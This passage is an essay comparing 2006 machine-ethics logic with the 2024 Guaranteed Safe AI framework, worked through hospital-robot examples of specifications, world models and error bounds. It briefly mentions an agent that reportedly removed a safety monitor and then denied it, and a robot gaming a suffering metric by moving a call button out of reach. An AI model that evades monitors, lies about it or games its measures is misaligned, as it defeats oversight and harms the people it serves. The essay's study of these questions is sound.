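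*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a broader objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thinks that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physics is next revised. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are accurate within known domains, and that a specification can require a system to stay inside them. They also concede that perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic to people, since this depends on facts about human cells that have to come from data. For a hospital, this concession matters more than Goertzel's worry, because the premises most likely to fail are mundane ones like the 0.003 figure.

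Dalrymple and colleagues propose bounding the probability that the world model is wrong. If that probability is at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps. With ε at one in 10,000, this lower bound is 99.97% for three steps. For a robot that makes one decision a minute, it falls to 36% after a week, or 10,080 steps. Someone also has to estimate ε from observations, and a model's average accuracy is a poor guide to it, because a model may predict well for nearly all patients but badly for the few whose kidneys are failing. Yu (2026) concludes in the survey *Towards Safe World Models* that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish safety, because errors in observations or in the predicted dynamics can lead to unsafe decisions.

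Another reply in "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" is that if an AI system is dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough. I find this only half convincing. It suggests that an accurate model can exist, perhaps inside the AI system, but not that people can obtain one in a form they can audit.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that the absence of a proof is itself dangerous. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. If a safety property has no proof, they conclude, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI system may find it. But the theorem shows only that a violation is consistent with the axioms. If the axioms leave out the lock on a medicine cupboard, they allow a model in which a thief empties the cupboard, even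 though the real lock would stop him. The conclusion follows only if the axioms describe the real system completely, which people have to check by examining the system.

The most practical answer is to keep observing after the proof is finished. Seshia and colleagues proposed in 2016 that designers identify the assumptions about the environment that a guarantee needs, and choose ones the system can check while it runs. R2 could check H2's kidney function before each dose and call a nurse if the result fell outside the range covered by the drug trial. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) sets out a more ambitious vision of agents that refine their world model as they act and verify their behaviour against it as part of the same process. In both cases, the guarantee openly depends on continuous observation, unlike the 2006 approach, which based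 trust on deduction.

### Where the framework came from

In 2016, Seshia's group described three inputs to verification: a system, its environment and a property. These correspond to the policy, the world model and the specification in the 2024 framework. The group also called for verifiers that return a number instead of yes or no, and for models whose transition probabilities can range over a set, to represent a learning algorithm's uncertainty. The 2024 tuple includes both features. Seshia co-wrote the GS AI paper with sixteen others, and it lists the 2022 version of his group's work among its central examples.

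Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, two more of the seventeen coauthors, had helped write *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016). It suggests verifying AI systems built from modules, such as predictive models, utility functions and policies, so that guarantees about the parts combine into guarantees about the whole. Tegmark and Omohundro trace their own approach to a 2013 paper by Omohundro and to talks they gave in 2018 and 2023. Omohundro also thanks Dalrymple for discussions.

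Dalrymple, Russell, Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio say they recognised how similar their plans were when they met at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and they call this "a key causal factor" in the paper's creation. ARIA published the first version of Dalrymple's programme thesis in February 2024, and the joint paper followed in May. Dalrymple also credits Eric Drexler's "open agency model" of 2023, which separates specifying a problem, solving it and checking the solution.

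The group writes that the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described in 1961, was arguably the first system with this three-part design, in which separate components model the world, specify a goal and verify a result. The Rensselaer paper also goes back to Newell and Simon, as its first sample proof is of a theorem that their Logic Theorist program had proved in 1956.

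The GS AI paper cites no work by Bringsjord, Arkin, Dennis or Fisher, and apparently nothing else from machine ethics. The closest entries in its reference list are a 2019 paper on "rulebooks", ranked sets of rules for self-driving cars, and a 2023 paper on how AI systems can benefit or wrong people. It also cites Asimov's story "Runaround" and Joy's essay, but only among warnings that AI might threaten humanity, whereas the Rensselaer group had used Asimov's laws as a sample ethical code. Tegmark and Omohundro ask which "Asimov-style laws" people could make precise enough to serve as specifications. Machine ethics researchers had worked on this question for almost two decades, but Tegmark and Omohundro cite only two published lists of AI principles on it.

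A missing citation is weak evidence that nobody was influenced. People pick up ideas from talks and conversations, and the GS AI paper's seven central examples are all by its own authors, so the list was not a survey of everyone with a similar idea. The 2006 paper also cites work by two people who later co-authored the GS AI paper. It cites Russell's textbook with Peter Norvig several times, and a 2001 article on the effectiveness of logic in computer science that Joseph Halpern co-wrote.

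A shared background in logic and formal verification is enough to explain the resemblance, since anyone with that background will want a set of rules, a description of the world and a mechanical check. Features peculiar to machine ethics would be better evidence of influence, but the GS AI paper contains neither the deontic operators nor the distinction between what ought to be and what an agent ought to do.

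## Writing the rules: from ethical codes to safety specifications

Someone has to write down what the machine may do before a prover or verifier can be used. The 2024 definition takes this specification, ψ, as given. Real rules are harder to write than the four codes in the 2006 hospital example, which are a line or two each, partly because the people who work alongside a machine break the rules.

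### When people break the rules

A robot that meets the two requirements of 2006 may still have to deal with other people's wrongdoing, though never its own. Bringsjord and colleagues illustrate this with a hospital version of Chisholm's paradox, in which a surgeon called Jones neglects his duty. Let s stand for "Jones performs the lifesaving surgery" and t for "Jones tells the patient he will perform it".

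1. ○s. Jones ought to perform the surgery.
2. ○(s → t). It ought to be that if Jones performs the surgery, he tells the patient.
3. ¬s → ○¬t. If Jones does not perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
4. ¬s. Jones does not perform the surgery.

All four statements could easily be true of a real hospital. In standard deontic logic, however, they lead to a contradiction:

5. ○s → ○t. This comes from line 2 and the axiom ○(P → Q) → (○P → ○Q).
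6. ○t. This comes from lines 1 and 5 by modus ponens.
7. ○¬t. This comes from lines 3 and 4 by modus ponens.
8. ¬○¬t. This comes from line 6 and the axiom ○P → ¬○¬P.

Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other, and in classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction, including statements that have nothing to do with Jones. Since line 7 is true, so is the statement "either line 7 is true or R1 may terminate life support", because an "or" statement needs only one true half. But line 7 is false according to line 8, so the other half must be true, and R1 may terminate life support. The same argument works for any action. Once the surgeon's missed operation is recorded, a robot that acts only on a proof of permissibility would therefore have a proof for every action it considered.

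Rewriting the premises does not help much. If line 3 becomes ○(¬s → ¬t), the contradiction disappears, but under line 6 Jones must still announce an operation he will not perform. The new line 3 also adds nothing, since it follows from line 1 alone, as does its opposite, ○(¬s → t). If line 2 becomes s → ○t instead, it is true because Jones does not operate, and s → ○¬t is true for the same reason.

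A standard remedy is a logic with an operator for "given A, it ought to be that B". Possible situations are ranked, and the statement holds if B is true in the best situations where A is true. In the best situations overall, Jones operates and tells the patient. In the best situations where he does not operate, he makes no false announcement. The two judgments no longer conflict, because they concern different sets of situations. In 2006, Bringsjord and colleagues knew of logics that could handle such cases and were trying to adapt and mechanise them.

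A numerical specification avoids this particular contradiction, because the world model treats Jones's lapse as a possible course of events and the verifier counts its risk. But a similar problem can arise. Suppose the specification limits the probability that a patient comes to harm tonight, and Jones has already harmed her. That probability is now 1 whatever the robot does, so a robot that fetches another surgeon scores no better than one that does nothing. Dalrymple and colleagues provide for something like this in their self-driving car example. The car has to meet a full specification in the scenarios its designers describe and a smaller, core specification outside them, and the rules have an order of priority. Here too, somebody has to decide in advance which conduct is second best.

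### Rules learned from ethicists

In 2014, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson presented GenEth, a machine ethics program that learns ethical principles from ethicists' judgments about particular cases rather than relying on hand-written rules. It uses inductive logic programming, which searches for general logical rules that fit a set of examples.

Suppose a patient refuses a drug, and a robot can either accept the refusal or challenge it. For each duty, such as preventing harm or respecting the patient's autonomy, each option receives a whole number, which is positive if the option satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. GenEth works with the differences between the options. If challenging the refusal scores 2 for preventing harm and accepting it scores −2, the difference is 4. Here are three cases with invented numbers:

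| Case | Difference for preventing harm | Difference for autonomy | Ethicist's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient refuses a lifesaving drug because of a false rumour | 4 | 2 | Challenge |
| Patient refuses a lifesaving drug out of a considered religious belief | 4 | −2 | Accept |
| Patient refuses a mild skin cream because of a false rumour | 1 | 2 | Accept |

The program starts with a rule that covers every case, "always challenge", and narrows it by raising the minimum differences until the rule fits the judgments. In this example, it could produce the rule "challenge if the difference is at least 2 for preventing harm and at least −1 for autonomy". If no single rule of this form fits all the cases, the program joins several with "or".

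The Andersons tested GenEth's principles on five ethicists, who each answered 28 multiple-choice questions. The ethicists agreed with the program on 123 of the 140 answers (88%). That total includes the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time, so the other four ethicists' agreement on 95 of 112 answers (85%) is more informative.

People can read a principle of this kind, so its weaknesses are easy to see. The three cases in the table would fit a minimum of 2, 3 or 4 for preventing harm equally well, so someone should ask an ethicist about a case where the difference is 3. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a more serious form of this problem in reward learning, where a program infers from human behaviour or feedback a function that scores outcomes. Even unlimited data from most sources would fit many different functions, and the learned function is typically not interpretable. GenEth's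 principles are interpretable only because people do a lot of ethical work before the learning starts, by choosing the relevant duties and turning each case into a handful of numbers.

### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues sort the ways of obtaining a specification into eight levels by how much safety each would bring if developers implemented it successfully. The hospital examples below are illustrations.

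| Level | Source of the rules | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No specification | A robot trained to imitate nurses |
| 1 | Human judges who go by intuition and preference | Nurses rate the robot's conduct |
| 2 | Natural-language rules that a black-box AI system interprets | "Do not let patients suffer needlessly" |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | At most three doses a night |
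| 4 | Formal logic that uses neural networks for some concepts | A limit on time in pain, with a network that judges pain from faces |
| 5 | Formal rules whose parts AI writes and people audit | AI drafts a rule for each drug, and pharmacists check it |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | A formal definition of harm to a patient |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in all contexts | None exists |

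The codes J to O\* belong at Level 3 because they cover only two actions. A realistic hospital code that classified every basic action would be closer to Level 6. GenEth is closest to Level 5.

The scale combines how exact a rule is with how much it covers, but a rule can rate high on one and low on the other. A Level 3 rule about doses is exact but does not apply to a robot that drops a patient. A Level 2 rule against needless suffering covers both dosing errors and drops, though nobody can prove that the robot complies. Which rule makes the hospital safer depends on which accidents are likely, and it would be sensible to have both.

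For narrow machines, Level 3 may be enough. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. They also note, following Seshia's group, that safety can be easier to define for a whole system than for its parts. For example, "the car does not hit anyone" can be defined in terms of positions and speeds, even though there may be no formula for recognising a pedestrian in a camera image.

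Rules are harder to write for open-ended systems. A chatbot should not give harmful advice, but whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the person who follows it. Designers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it *believes* to be harmful, but a verifier would then need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. A simpler, measurable stand-in for harm may work well until a system optimises for it. This is Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the hospital measures suffering by how often patients press the call button, R2 can score well by moving the button out of reach. More capable systems will be better at finding such loopholes.

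Partly for this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues do not allow specifications to be unbounded scores. A system must be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that it has no reason to optimize further. For example, a specification could require a robot to keep the risk below 1%, but not to make patients as comfortable as possible, because the robot could never finish that task. Permission in deontic logic is similar, because a robot that may do any of several things need not search for the best one.

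### A formula with probabilities

Dalrymple and colleagues mention probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson published in 1994, as one possible language for specifications. It describes how a system may develop over time and how likely each development is. A rule for H2's pain medication could look like this, with one time step per minute:

P≥1 [ G ( pain → P≥0.95 [ F≤10 dose ] ) ]

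G means "at all times from now on", and F≤10 means "at some point within ten steps". The formula means that, with probability 1, whenever H2 is in severe pain, she has a probability of at least 0.95 of receiving a dose within ten minutes.

Suppose each attempt to deliver a dose takes R2 five minutes and succeeds with probability 0.8, independently of the others. R2 can make two attempts in ten minutes, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, so R2 meets the requirement. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.75, the chance is only about 0.94, and R2 does not meet the requirement.

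If R2 stands idle, the formula is false unless somebody else, such as a nurse, brings the drug. In the 2006 logic, by contrast, Horty's operators were designed to express that R2 *itself* ought to see to it that the patient gets the drug. PCTL also has no symbol for "ought", so the obligation lies in the hospital's decision to require that the formula be true.

Two reasonable formulas can conflict. With the figures used earlier, a fourth dose would raise the worst-case risk of harm above the overseers' limit of 0.01. If H2's severe pain may return four times in one night, every policy breaks either that limit or the ten-minute rule. The verifier would at least reveal the conflict before R2 starts work, but the hospital would still have to decide which requirement to relax.

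### A causal definition of harm

"Pain" and "dose" describe conditions that a nurse could check. "Harm" is harder to define, and an appendix to the 2024 paper proposes a definition that builds on work by Sander Beckers and colleagues. It uses a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations that show how each depends on others. In H2's case, the delivery time affects how long she is in pain, which affects the outcome of the night. To find out what would have happened with a different delivery time, we change that value, leave everything upstream as it was and recalculate everything downstream.

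The model has two further ingredients. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, where 1 is the best, and there is a default utility that represents what is normal or expected in the situation. An event harms if it meets two conditions:

- The utility of the actual outcome is lower than the default.
- The event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome instead of a better one.

Suppose late medication leads to an outcome with utility 0.4 and prompt medication to one with utility 0.8, and R2 delivers late. The second condition is met because prompt delivery would have led to a better outcome. If the default is 0.7, the first condition is also met, since 0.4 is less than 0.7, and the delay counts as harm. If the default is 0.3, the first condition fails and the delay does not count as harm, even though R2 did the same thing and H2 suffered just as much.

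A default of 0.7 might reflect a hospital where patients normally get prompt relief, and 0.3 one where they normally wait for hours. An administrator could therefore make delays count as harmless by making them normal. Choosing the default means deciding what H2 is entitled to expect, which is a moral choice that no verifier can check. In this example, the result depends only on whether the default is above 0.4. It is the same for 0.41 and 0.99, because the definition determines only whether there is harm, not how much.

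The sample specification in ARIA's first thesis uses a different baseline. It forbids harm to anyone who would have been unharmed if the AI system had done nothing. If R2 does nothing and no nurse steps in, H2 is in pain all night. She would have been harmed anyway, so a long delay does not violate the specification.

Whether an action counts as harm also depends on whose utility the model contains. According to the appendix, a model can combine several outcomes into one without loss of generality. This is mathematically correct, but a combined utility can hide harm to one person. For example, R1 could terminate H1's life support to obtain organs for five other people. If utility is the share of the six who survive, termination gives 5/6 and leaving the machine on gives 1/6. With a default of 0.5, R1 does harm by keeping H1 alive, which reproduces the harsh utilitarian code J. If each person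 has a separate utility, termination harms H1. Whether leaving the machine on harms the other five then depends on their defaults. It does not if their default is 0, on the view that nobody is entitled to expect another patient's organs.

The appendix also simplifies the test for causation, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. If R2 delays the drug on a night when the pharmacy is also late, H2 would have waited even without R2's delay. The same is true of the pharmacy's delay, so under the simplified test neither delay harms her. The full theory of causation that Beckers and colleagues use is meant to handle such cases. Dalrymple and colleagues call their definition a starting point and expect it to be very hard to apply in a complex world model.

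### From permission to a limit on risk

Between 2006 and 2024, the typical rule changed from "this action is permissible under this ethical code" to "the risk is below this limit". Neither kind of rule covers everything a hospital needs.

A code that only sorts actions into permitted, forbidden and obligatory cannot represent probability. Every injection carries some risk, so a strict reading of "do not harm patients" forbids all injections, and a looser reading needs a risk threshold that the code does not contain. O\* obliges R2 to deliver the drug on time, but it does not specify whether a robot that fails one night in a thousand is reliable enough to deploy.

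A limit on risk, on the other hand, can leave out who bears the risk and why. Suppose a hospital treats 100 patients and accepts an average risk of 1%. One robot exposes each patient to a 1% chance of harm. Another poses no risk to 99 patients but is certain to harm the one who cannot pay. Both meet the limit. The hospital can rule out the second robot by requiring that the risk be at most 1% for *each* patient, but somebody has to think to add that requirement. A limit on risk can also leave out consent. A patient who has refused a drug is wronged if R2 injects it anyway, even if the risk is practically zero.

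A specification can include a rule such as "no dose without recorded consent", and an ethical code can include probabilities, but each format encourages its writers to notice different things. Dalrymple and colleagues also discuss societal risk curves, which limit how many accidents of each size may happen per year. A hospital might accept ten harmless mix-ups a year but only one serious injury in twenty years. Such a curve is better than a single number, but it still counts harms without taking into account whether anyone had a right to be spared them.

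### Rules in ordinary language

In 2006 Bringsjord and colleagues did not expect machines to work directly with natural language "for the foreseeable future". Today developers train models to follow rules in ordinary English. OpenAI publishes such rules in its Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document OpenAI's "formal framework for model behavior", though it is not formal in the sense that a computer could check a proof about it.

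OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The new text warns against following instructions only literally, which fails in cases nobody anticipated, and against privately deciding what someone "really" wants, which replaces that person's judgment with the model's. The model should instead raise overlooked consequences and leave the decision to the user. For example, if a user wants to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it.

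Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers OpenAI's rules deontological, meaning that they require or forbid kinds of action. He contrasts them with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. AI companies' rulebooks thus differ on a question that also divided the ethical theories in the 2006 paper. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and do not show what the model should do in difficult cases.

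Rules of this kind belong at Level 2. Dalrymple and colleagues do not defend the rank of each level separately, but the rest of their framework explains why this one is low. The verifier has to compute or estimate ψ(π, m), which it cannot do if "harm" means whatever a neural network takes it to mean on a given occasion. The network's reading may change with the wording of a request, and an auditor who studies the English text learns little about how the network will apply it. Publishing a rule also does not make a model follow it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. A week before the update, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

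There is still a good case for natural-language rules. They apply even in situations that no writer of formulas foresaw, where the 2006 robot would have stopped and waited for its overseers. Patients and nurses can also read them and object to them, whereas few could spot an error in a PCTL formula. Formal rules also still require interpretation. Whoever sets the default utility at 0.7 is interpreting "harm" too, but in advance and for all cases at once. And a Level 4 specification relies on a neural network to recognise pain, so part of it is as opaque as Level 2. The advantage of Level 4 is that the opaque part is smaller and has a narrow task, which people can test separately.

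### Turning intentions into formulas

Language models can also help translate ordinary language into formal rules. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, argues that this translation will determine whether AI makes software more reliable or only produces more of it. His example is a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user may want to keep one copy of each number (1, 2, 3, 4) or remove every number that appears twice (1, 3, 4). A typical model silently picks the first reading, whereas a formal specification would force an explicit choice between the two.

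Lahiri describes a range of specifications. The simplest are tests, which give the right output for particular inputs. Contracts state conditions that the output must always meet. A program can check these conditions while it runs, or a verifier can prove that they hold for every input if they are written in a suitable language. The most complete specifications are written in specialised languages, and a computer can generate correct code from them. The system 3DGen has used AI to translate the English descriptions of 20 network formats into such a language and produced verified programs to read them.

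The main obstacle is that only the user can say whether a specification is right. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) calls a program correct if it belongs to U, the set of programs the user would accept. Its analysis assumes an oracle, an ideal translator that turns the user's request into the best matching specification, and expects the programs that meet this specification to include all of U. Programs outside U may also meet it, so even with a perfect translator, a program can pass the check and still not be what the user wanted.

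Lahiri proposes to measure the quality of a specification with examples. It should accept every correct pair of input and output, and reject the pair if the output is changed to a wrong one. He describes a case in which expert reviewers had rated a specification for finding the common elements of two lists as "strong". It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repetitions. Automated checks showed that an empty list always passes, because the specification did not require the result to include *all* the common elements. A safety specification that an idle robot satisfies has the same flaw, and the experts had missed it in a task far simpler than nursing.

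Another system, TiCoder, generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which output is right. In a small study of 15 professional developers working on short benchmark problems, the share of AI-written code that they evaluated correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The method suggests a remedy for Mowshowitz's complaint, since the useful examples are those on which plausible readings of a rule differ. GenEth also worked from judgments about cases, and overseers could try the approach on a hospital code. A program could show them a night on which two draft rules lead R2 to act differently, and ask which action they prefer.

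Lahiri notes that most results concern small, self-contained functions and that it is not even clear what a contract would mean for some kinds of real software. A requirement such as "the patient is comfortable" is even further from what existing tools can check. ARIA nonetheless now expects trust to concentrate in specifications.

### Who chooses

Bringsjord and colleagues quote Leibniz's hope that two disputing philosophers could one day say "Let us calculate". But in their method, the calculation begins only after the overseers have chosen an ethical code, and the patients have no part in that choice.

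Dalrymple and colleagues think collective deliberation should ideally set the limits on risk, because AI will affect most areas of life and as many people as possible should have a say in it. Explicit specifications could also help parties who distrust each other, such as rival states, because each could check a proof that the other's system meets the agreed rules. The paper compares this to nuclear treaties, several of which were ratified largely because countries could verify each other's conduct.

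It does not say who should deliberate, how they should vote or what happens if they disagree. The word "ideally" also means that a system can still qualify as guaranteed safe if its maker alone sets the limit.

Current practice is closer to the 2006 approach, except that a company takes the role of the hospital's overseers. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Model Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Most of the rules are defaults that developers and users can change, so individual users have more influence than H1 and H2 would have had. OpenAI also asks members of the public where they disagree with the balance the document strikes, but the company decides what to do with their answers.

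Public deliberation about a formal specification would have to cover numbers that look technical. A citizens' panel could easily agree that patients in severe pain should get medication quickly. It would be less likely to discuss whether the probability in the formula should be 0.95 or 0.99, or whether the default utility should be above 0.4, and engineers might set both without noticing that they had made a moral decision. Showing the panel concrete cases, as TiCoder does with developers, would make some of these choices visible. A developer clarifies what he wants by rejecting a test, but concrete cases might not settle a disagreement between citizens about how long a patient may wait, because they may already understand each other.

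## Describing the world: from hand-written facts to learned world models

A rule such as "a patient in severe pain gets a dose within ten minutes" is useful only to a machine that can tell who is a patient, who is in pain and which bottle holds the drug. In the 2006 method, people supply most of this knowledge in advance through the domain theory, which covers everything from general truths about time to the hospital's floor plan. Bringsjord and colleagues also call for a signature, the list of symbols that formulas may contain. A hospital's signature would include Patient, Medication and Surgical-Procedure. The computer receives these symbols but not their meanings, so nothing in the logic connects Patient with the people in the beds, and sensors have to make that connection.

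### A wrong label and a valid proof

Suppose robot R2 is about to give H2 a painkiller and constructs this proof:

1. Painkiller(bottle7). This comes from R2's label reader.
2. InPain(h2). This comes from a nurse's note.
3. For all x and y, if Painkiller(x) and InPain(y), then R2 may give x to y. This is part of the ethical code.
4. R2 may give bottle7 to h2. This comes from lines 1 to 3.

A pharmacist has put the wrong label on bottle 7, which contains a muscle relaxant that stops patients from breathing. The proof is still valid and any checker will accept it, but the injection may kill H2. Philosophers and AI researchers call the difficulty of tying symbols to the things they stand for the symbol grounding problem. Better logic does not help with it, because all the proofs would remain valid even if someone swapped the words "painkiller" and "relaxant" in every formula.

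Such errors can matter even when they are rare. In a hospital that gives 1,000 doses a day, a reader that is right 99.9% of the time leads to about one wrong bottle a day, even though the proof for each one is valid.

The 2024 framework can do better here because it distinguishes the state of the world from what the system observes. Suppose one bottle in 1,000 holds the wrong drug, and the reader misses 1% of them. The probability that a dose is wrong is then about 0.00001. Over three doses, this adds 0.00003 to the worst-case risk of 0.009 from the drug itself, so the total stays within the overseers' limit of 0.01.

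A second sensor can reduce the error further. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two components fail independently, each at most once in n cases, they fail together at most once in n² cases. Two independent readers that each miss one wrong bottle in 100 would both miss only one in 10,000. But if both read the printed label, both will pass a bottle that the pharmacist labelled wrongly. Their failures are then not independent, and checking the proof will not reveal this.

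In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Briggs criticised machine ethics as a whole for concentrating on how to choose the right action in a well-described situation. Researchers had assumed that the robot already knew the morally relevant facts, such as whether a soldier was surrendering. Briggs argued that even a robot with a perfect ethical reasoner would act wrongly if the reasoner received wrong inputs.

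### The frame problem

A robot also needs formulas that describe what its actions change. Suppose R2 moves H2 to room 12, and a formula states that H2 is then in room 12. That formula doesn't imply that H1's life support is still on. Someone has to add that moving H2 leaves H1's life support unchanged, along with the lights, the doors and everything else the move doesn't affect. With 20 actions and 100 facts, this could take almost 2,000 formulas. The frame problem, in its original, narrow form, is how to state what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unchanged fact.

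A common remedy is to write one formula for each fact. For example, H1 is on life support after an action if the action switches the life support on, or if it was already on and the action does not switch it off. This takes 100 formulas instead of 2,000, but each is right only if its writer thought of every action that could change the fact. If the formula mentions only the switch, R2 can prove that H1 will stay on life support and still unplug her when its trolley catches the power cable.

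Under the 2006 rule, if R2 has too few formulas about what stays the same, it cannot prove that its actions are harmless, so it stops and calls its overseers. If the formulas are too sweeping, R2 can complete its proofs but may do harm.

Briggs, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, uses the term more broadly to mean the difficulty of working out which consequences of an action matter. He imagines a robot among towers of coloured soda cans. Its only ethical rule is that it must not knock down a tower that does not belong to its operator. The red tower belongs to someone who is absent, so the robot refuses the command "knock down the red tower". The operator then steers it until it faces the red tower and tells it to go straight. The robot drives through the cans because nobody gave it a formula that connects going straight with falling towers.

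Adding that formula is easy, but the programmers must also cover cases where the red tower is hidden behind another or a neighbouring tower topples into it. If the robot can also throw things or repaint towers, there are far more cases to cover. A robot that derived every consequence before acting might never move. Briggs mentions a military robot that, while an enemy attacks, considers millions of ways its operators could misuse it.

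A world model of the 2024 kind predicts whole states, so its output includes a prediction for every variable in them. But the designers still have to choose the variables, and a model with no variable for the power cable cannot predict that R2 will pull the cable out.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models, as they do specifications, by how much safety each kind would bring if developers implemented it successfully. The hospital examples below are illustrations.

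| Level | World model | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions stay implicit in the training data | A robot trained on recordings of nurses |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts H2's breathing after a dose |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against models they know | A program that proposes theories of how the drug acts, and should give the textbook theory a reasonable probability |
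| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | A model of dose, kidney function and breathing in which pharmacologists have checked every link |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | A model of the drug pump's motor, derived from mechanics and electromagnetism |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | "The control program never issues a fourth dose command", whatever happens on the ward |

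At Level 4, an abstraction is sound if it leaves out detail but never excludes anything the detailed laws allow. The hand-written formulas of 2006 fit Level 3 best because experts can read all of them, although they contain no probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues place hand-made models at Level 4 or 5 and mention epidemic simulators among their examples. That placement does not fit their definitions, because epidemic simulators are not derived from physics.

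Level 5 is the highest level on the scale, but it covers the fewest rules. In some possible worlds a single dose kills, so no rule about harm to patients can hold in every possible world. Level 5 suits rules about the machine's own outputs. The 2024 paper therefore suggests mixing levels within one system, with rigorous models of the sensors and weaker models of the system's dealings with people. A guarantee that depends on both is no more reliable than the weaker model.

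When engineers cannot write a model by hand, they can have a language model write it as a probabilistic program, which makes random choices. Running the program many times shows how likely each outcome is according to the model. People can read such a program, but its predictions may be poor. Another method, Bayesian induction, assigns a probability to each of many theories and raises the probability of those that predicted the data well. This guards against a common fault of learned models, making wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations. Exact Bayesian induction usually takes far too much computation, so researchers approximate it with neural networks or random sampling.

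Developers could instead make the AI system itself readable and prove things about it directly. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that to be harder in many cases, because a good policy can be much more complicated than the world it acts in. For example, a program that plays chess well is much longer than the rules of chess, which fit on a page. The researchers accept that only experience will show which approach is easier in a given domain. Their argument is stronger for chess, where people invented the rules, than for a hospital, where the world to be described includes human physiology.

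### Known odds and unknown odds

Suppose some patients clear the painkiller from their bodies quickly and others slowly, and we know the probabilities involved. The third dose harms a fast clearer with probability 0.001 and a slow clearer with probability 0.02. If one patient in ten is a slow clearer, the risk for a patient picked at random is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0029.

If nobody knows the proportion of slow clearers on the ward, the uncertainty is Knightian. The verifier then has to allow for the worst distribution in the model's set, in which every patient is a slow clearer and the risk is 0.02. A hospital that finds this too cautious has to learn more, for example by testing H2's kidneys. It should arguably do this anyway, because an average risk of 0.0029 understates the risk to a slow clearer.

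Sets can also make the verifier too cautious, because in the 2024 definition the model returns a new set of distributions at every step. Suppose a drug pump has a constant bias, either 10% fast or 10% slow. R2 could measure the flow for an hour and then correct for the bias. But unless the designers make the bias part of the state, the verifier has to allow for a pump that switches from slow to fast just after the correction, and it may reject a good policy.

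### People who may do anything within limits

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate, and say that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They propose instead to leave people's choices open, which computer scientists call nondeterminism. The model contains a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier checks the specification against every combination.

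For example, suppose H2 must not receive more than three doses in a night, and a nurse may also give her the drug without recording it. If the model limits the nurse to one dose, R2 passes by giving at most two. If the limit is three, R2 passes only by giving none. If there is no limit, no policy passes, because the nurse could give four doses herself. The method can therefore cover a nurse who forgets to record doses without predicting what she will do. However, under the one-dose limit, H2 gets only two doses on nights when the nurse gives none, and somebody still has to justify the limit on the nurse.

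Lies are harder to handle. In Briggs's story, the designers' next robot believes whatever its operator tells it, so the operator claims that the robot's sensor is broken and the red tower is really green. An improved version trusts its own sensors, but the operator tells it that the owner has given him the tower. A third version stops believing anyone who has ordered something unethical. The operator cannot trick it, but honest users who mixed up two towers can no longer explain their mistake.

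A guarantee that covers everything an operator might say would require a robot at least as suspicious as the third one. Briggs concludes instead that the robot has to work out what people believe and intend, including whether the operator knows the rule, realises that going straight will destroy the tower, and still wants to go ahead. But this requires a model of human minds, which nondeterminism was supposed to make unnecessary.

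### How errors in the model add up

Dalrymple and colleagues let ε be the highest chance of a modelling error at any one step. If the model has been right so far, it is right at the next step with probability at least 1 − ε. Multiplying over n steps gives their lower bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ on the probability that the model is right throughout. As long as the model is right, the proof covers what happens.

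The table gives the results for 10,000 steps, or about a week at one decision a minute. It also shows how much error-free experience would support each value of ε with 95% confidence (about 3/ε trials).

| ε | Lower bound over 10,000 steps | Error-free steps needed | Time at one step a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.37 | 30,000 | 3 weeks |
| 0.00001 | 0.90 | 300,000 | 7 months |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 3 million | 6 years |

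A hundred robots could collect the six years of data in three weeks if conditions on their wards were alike and did not change. Testing is unreliable because it relies on the same assumption.

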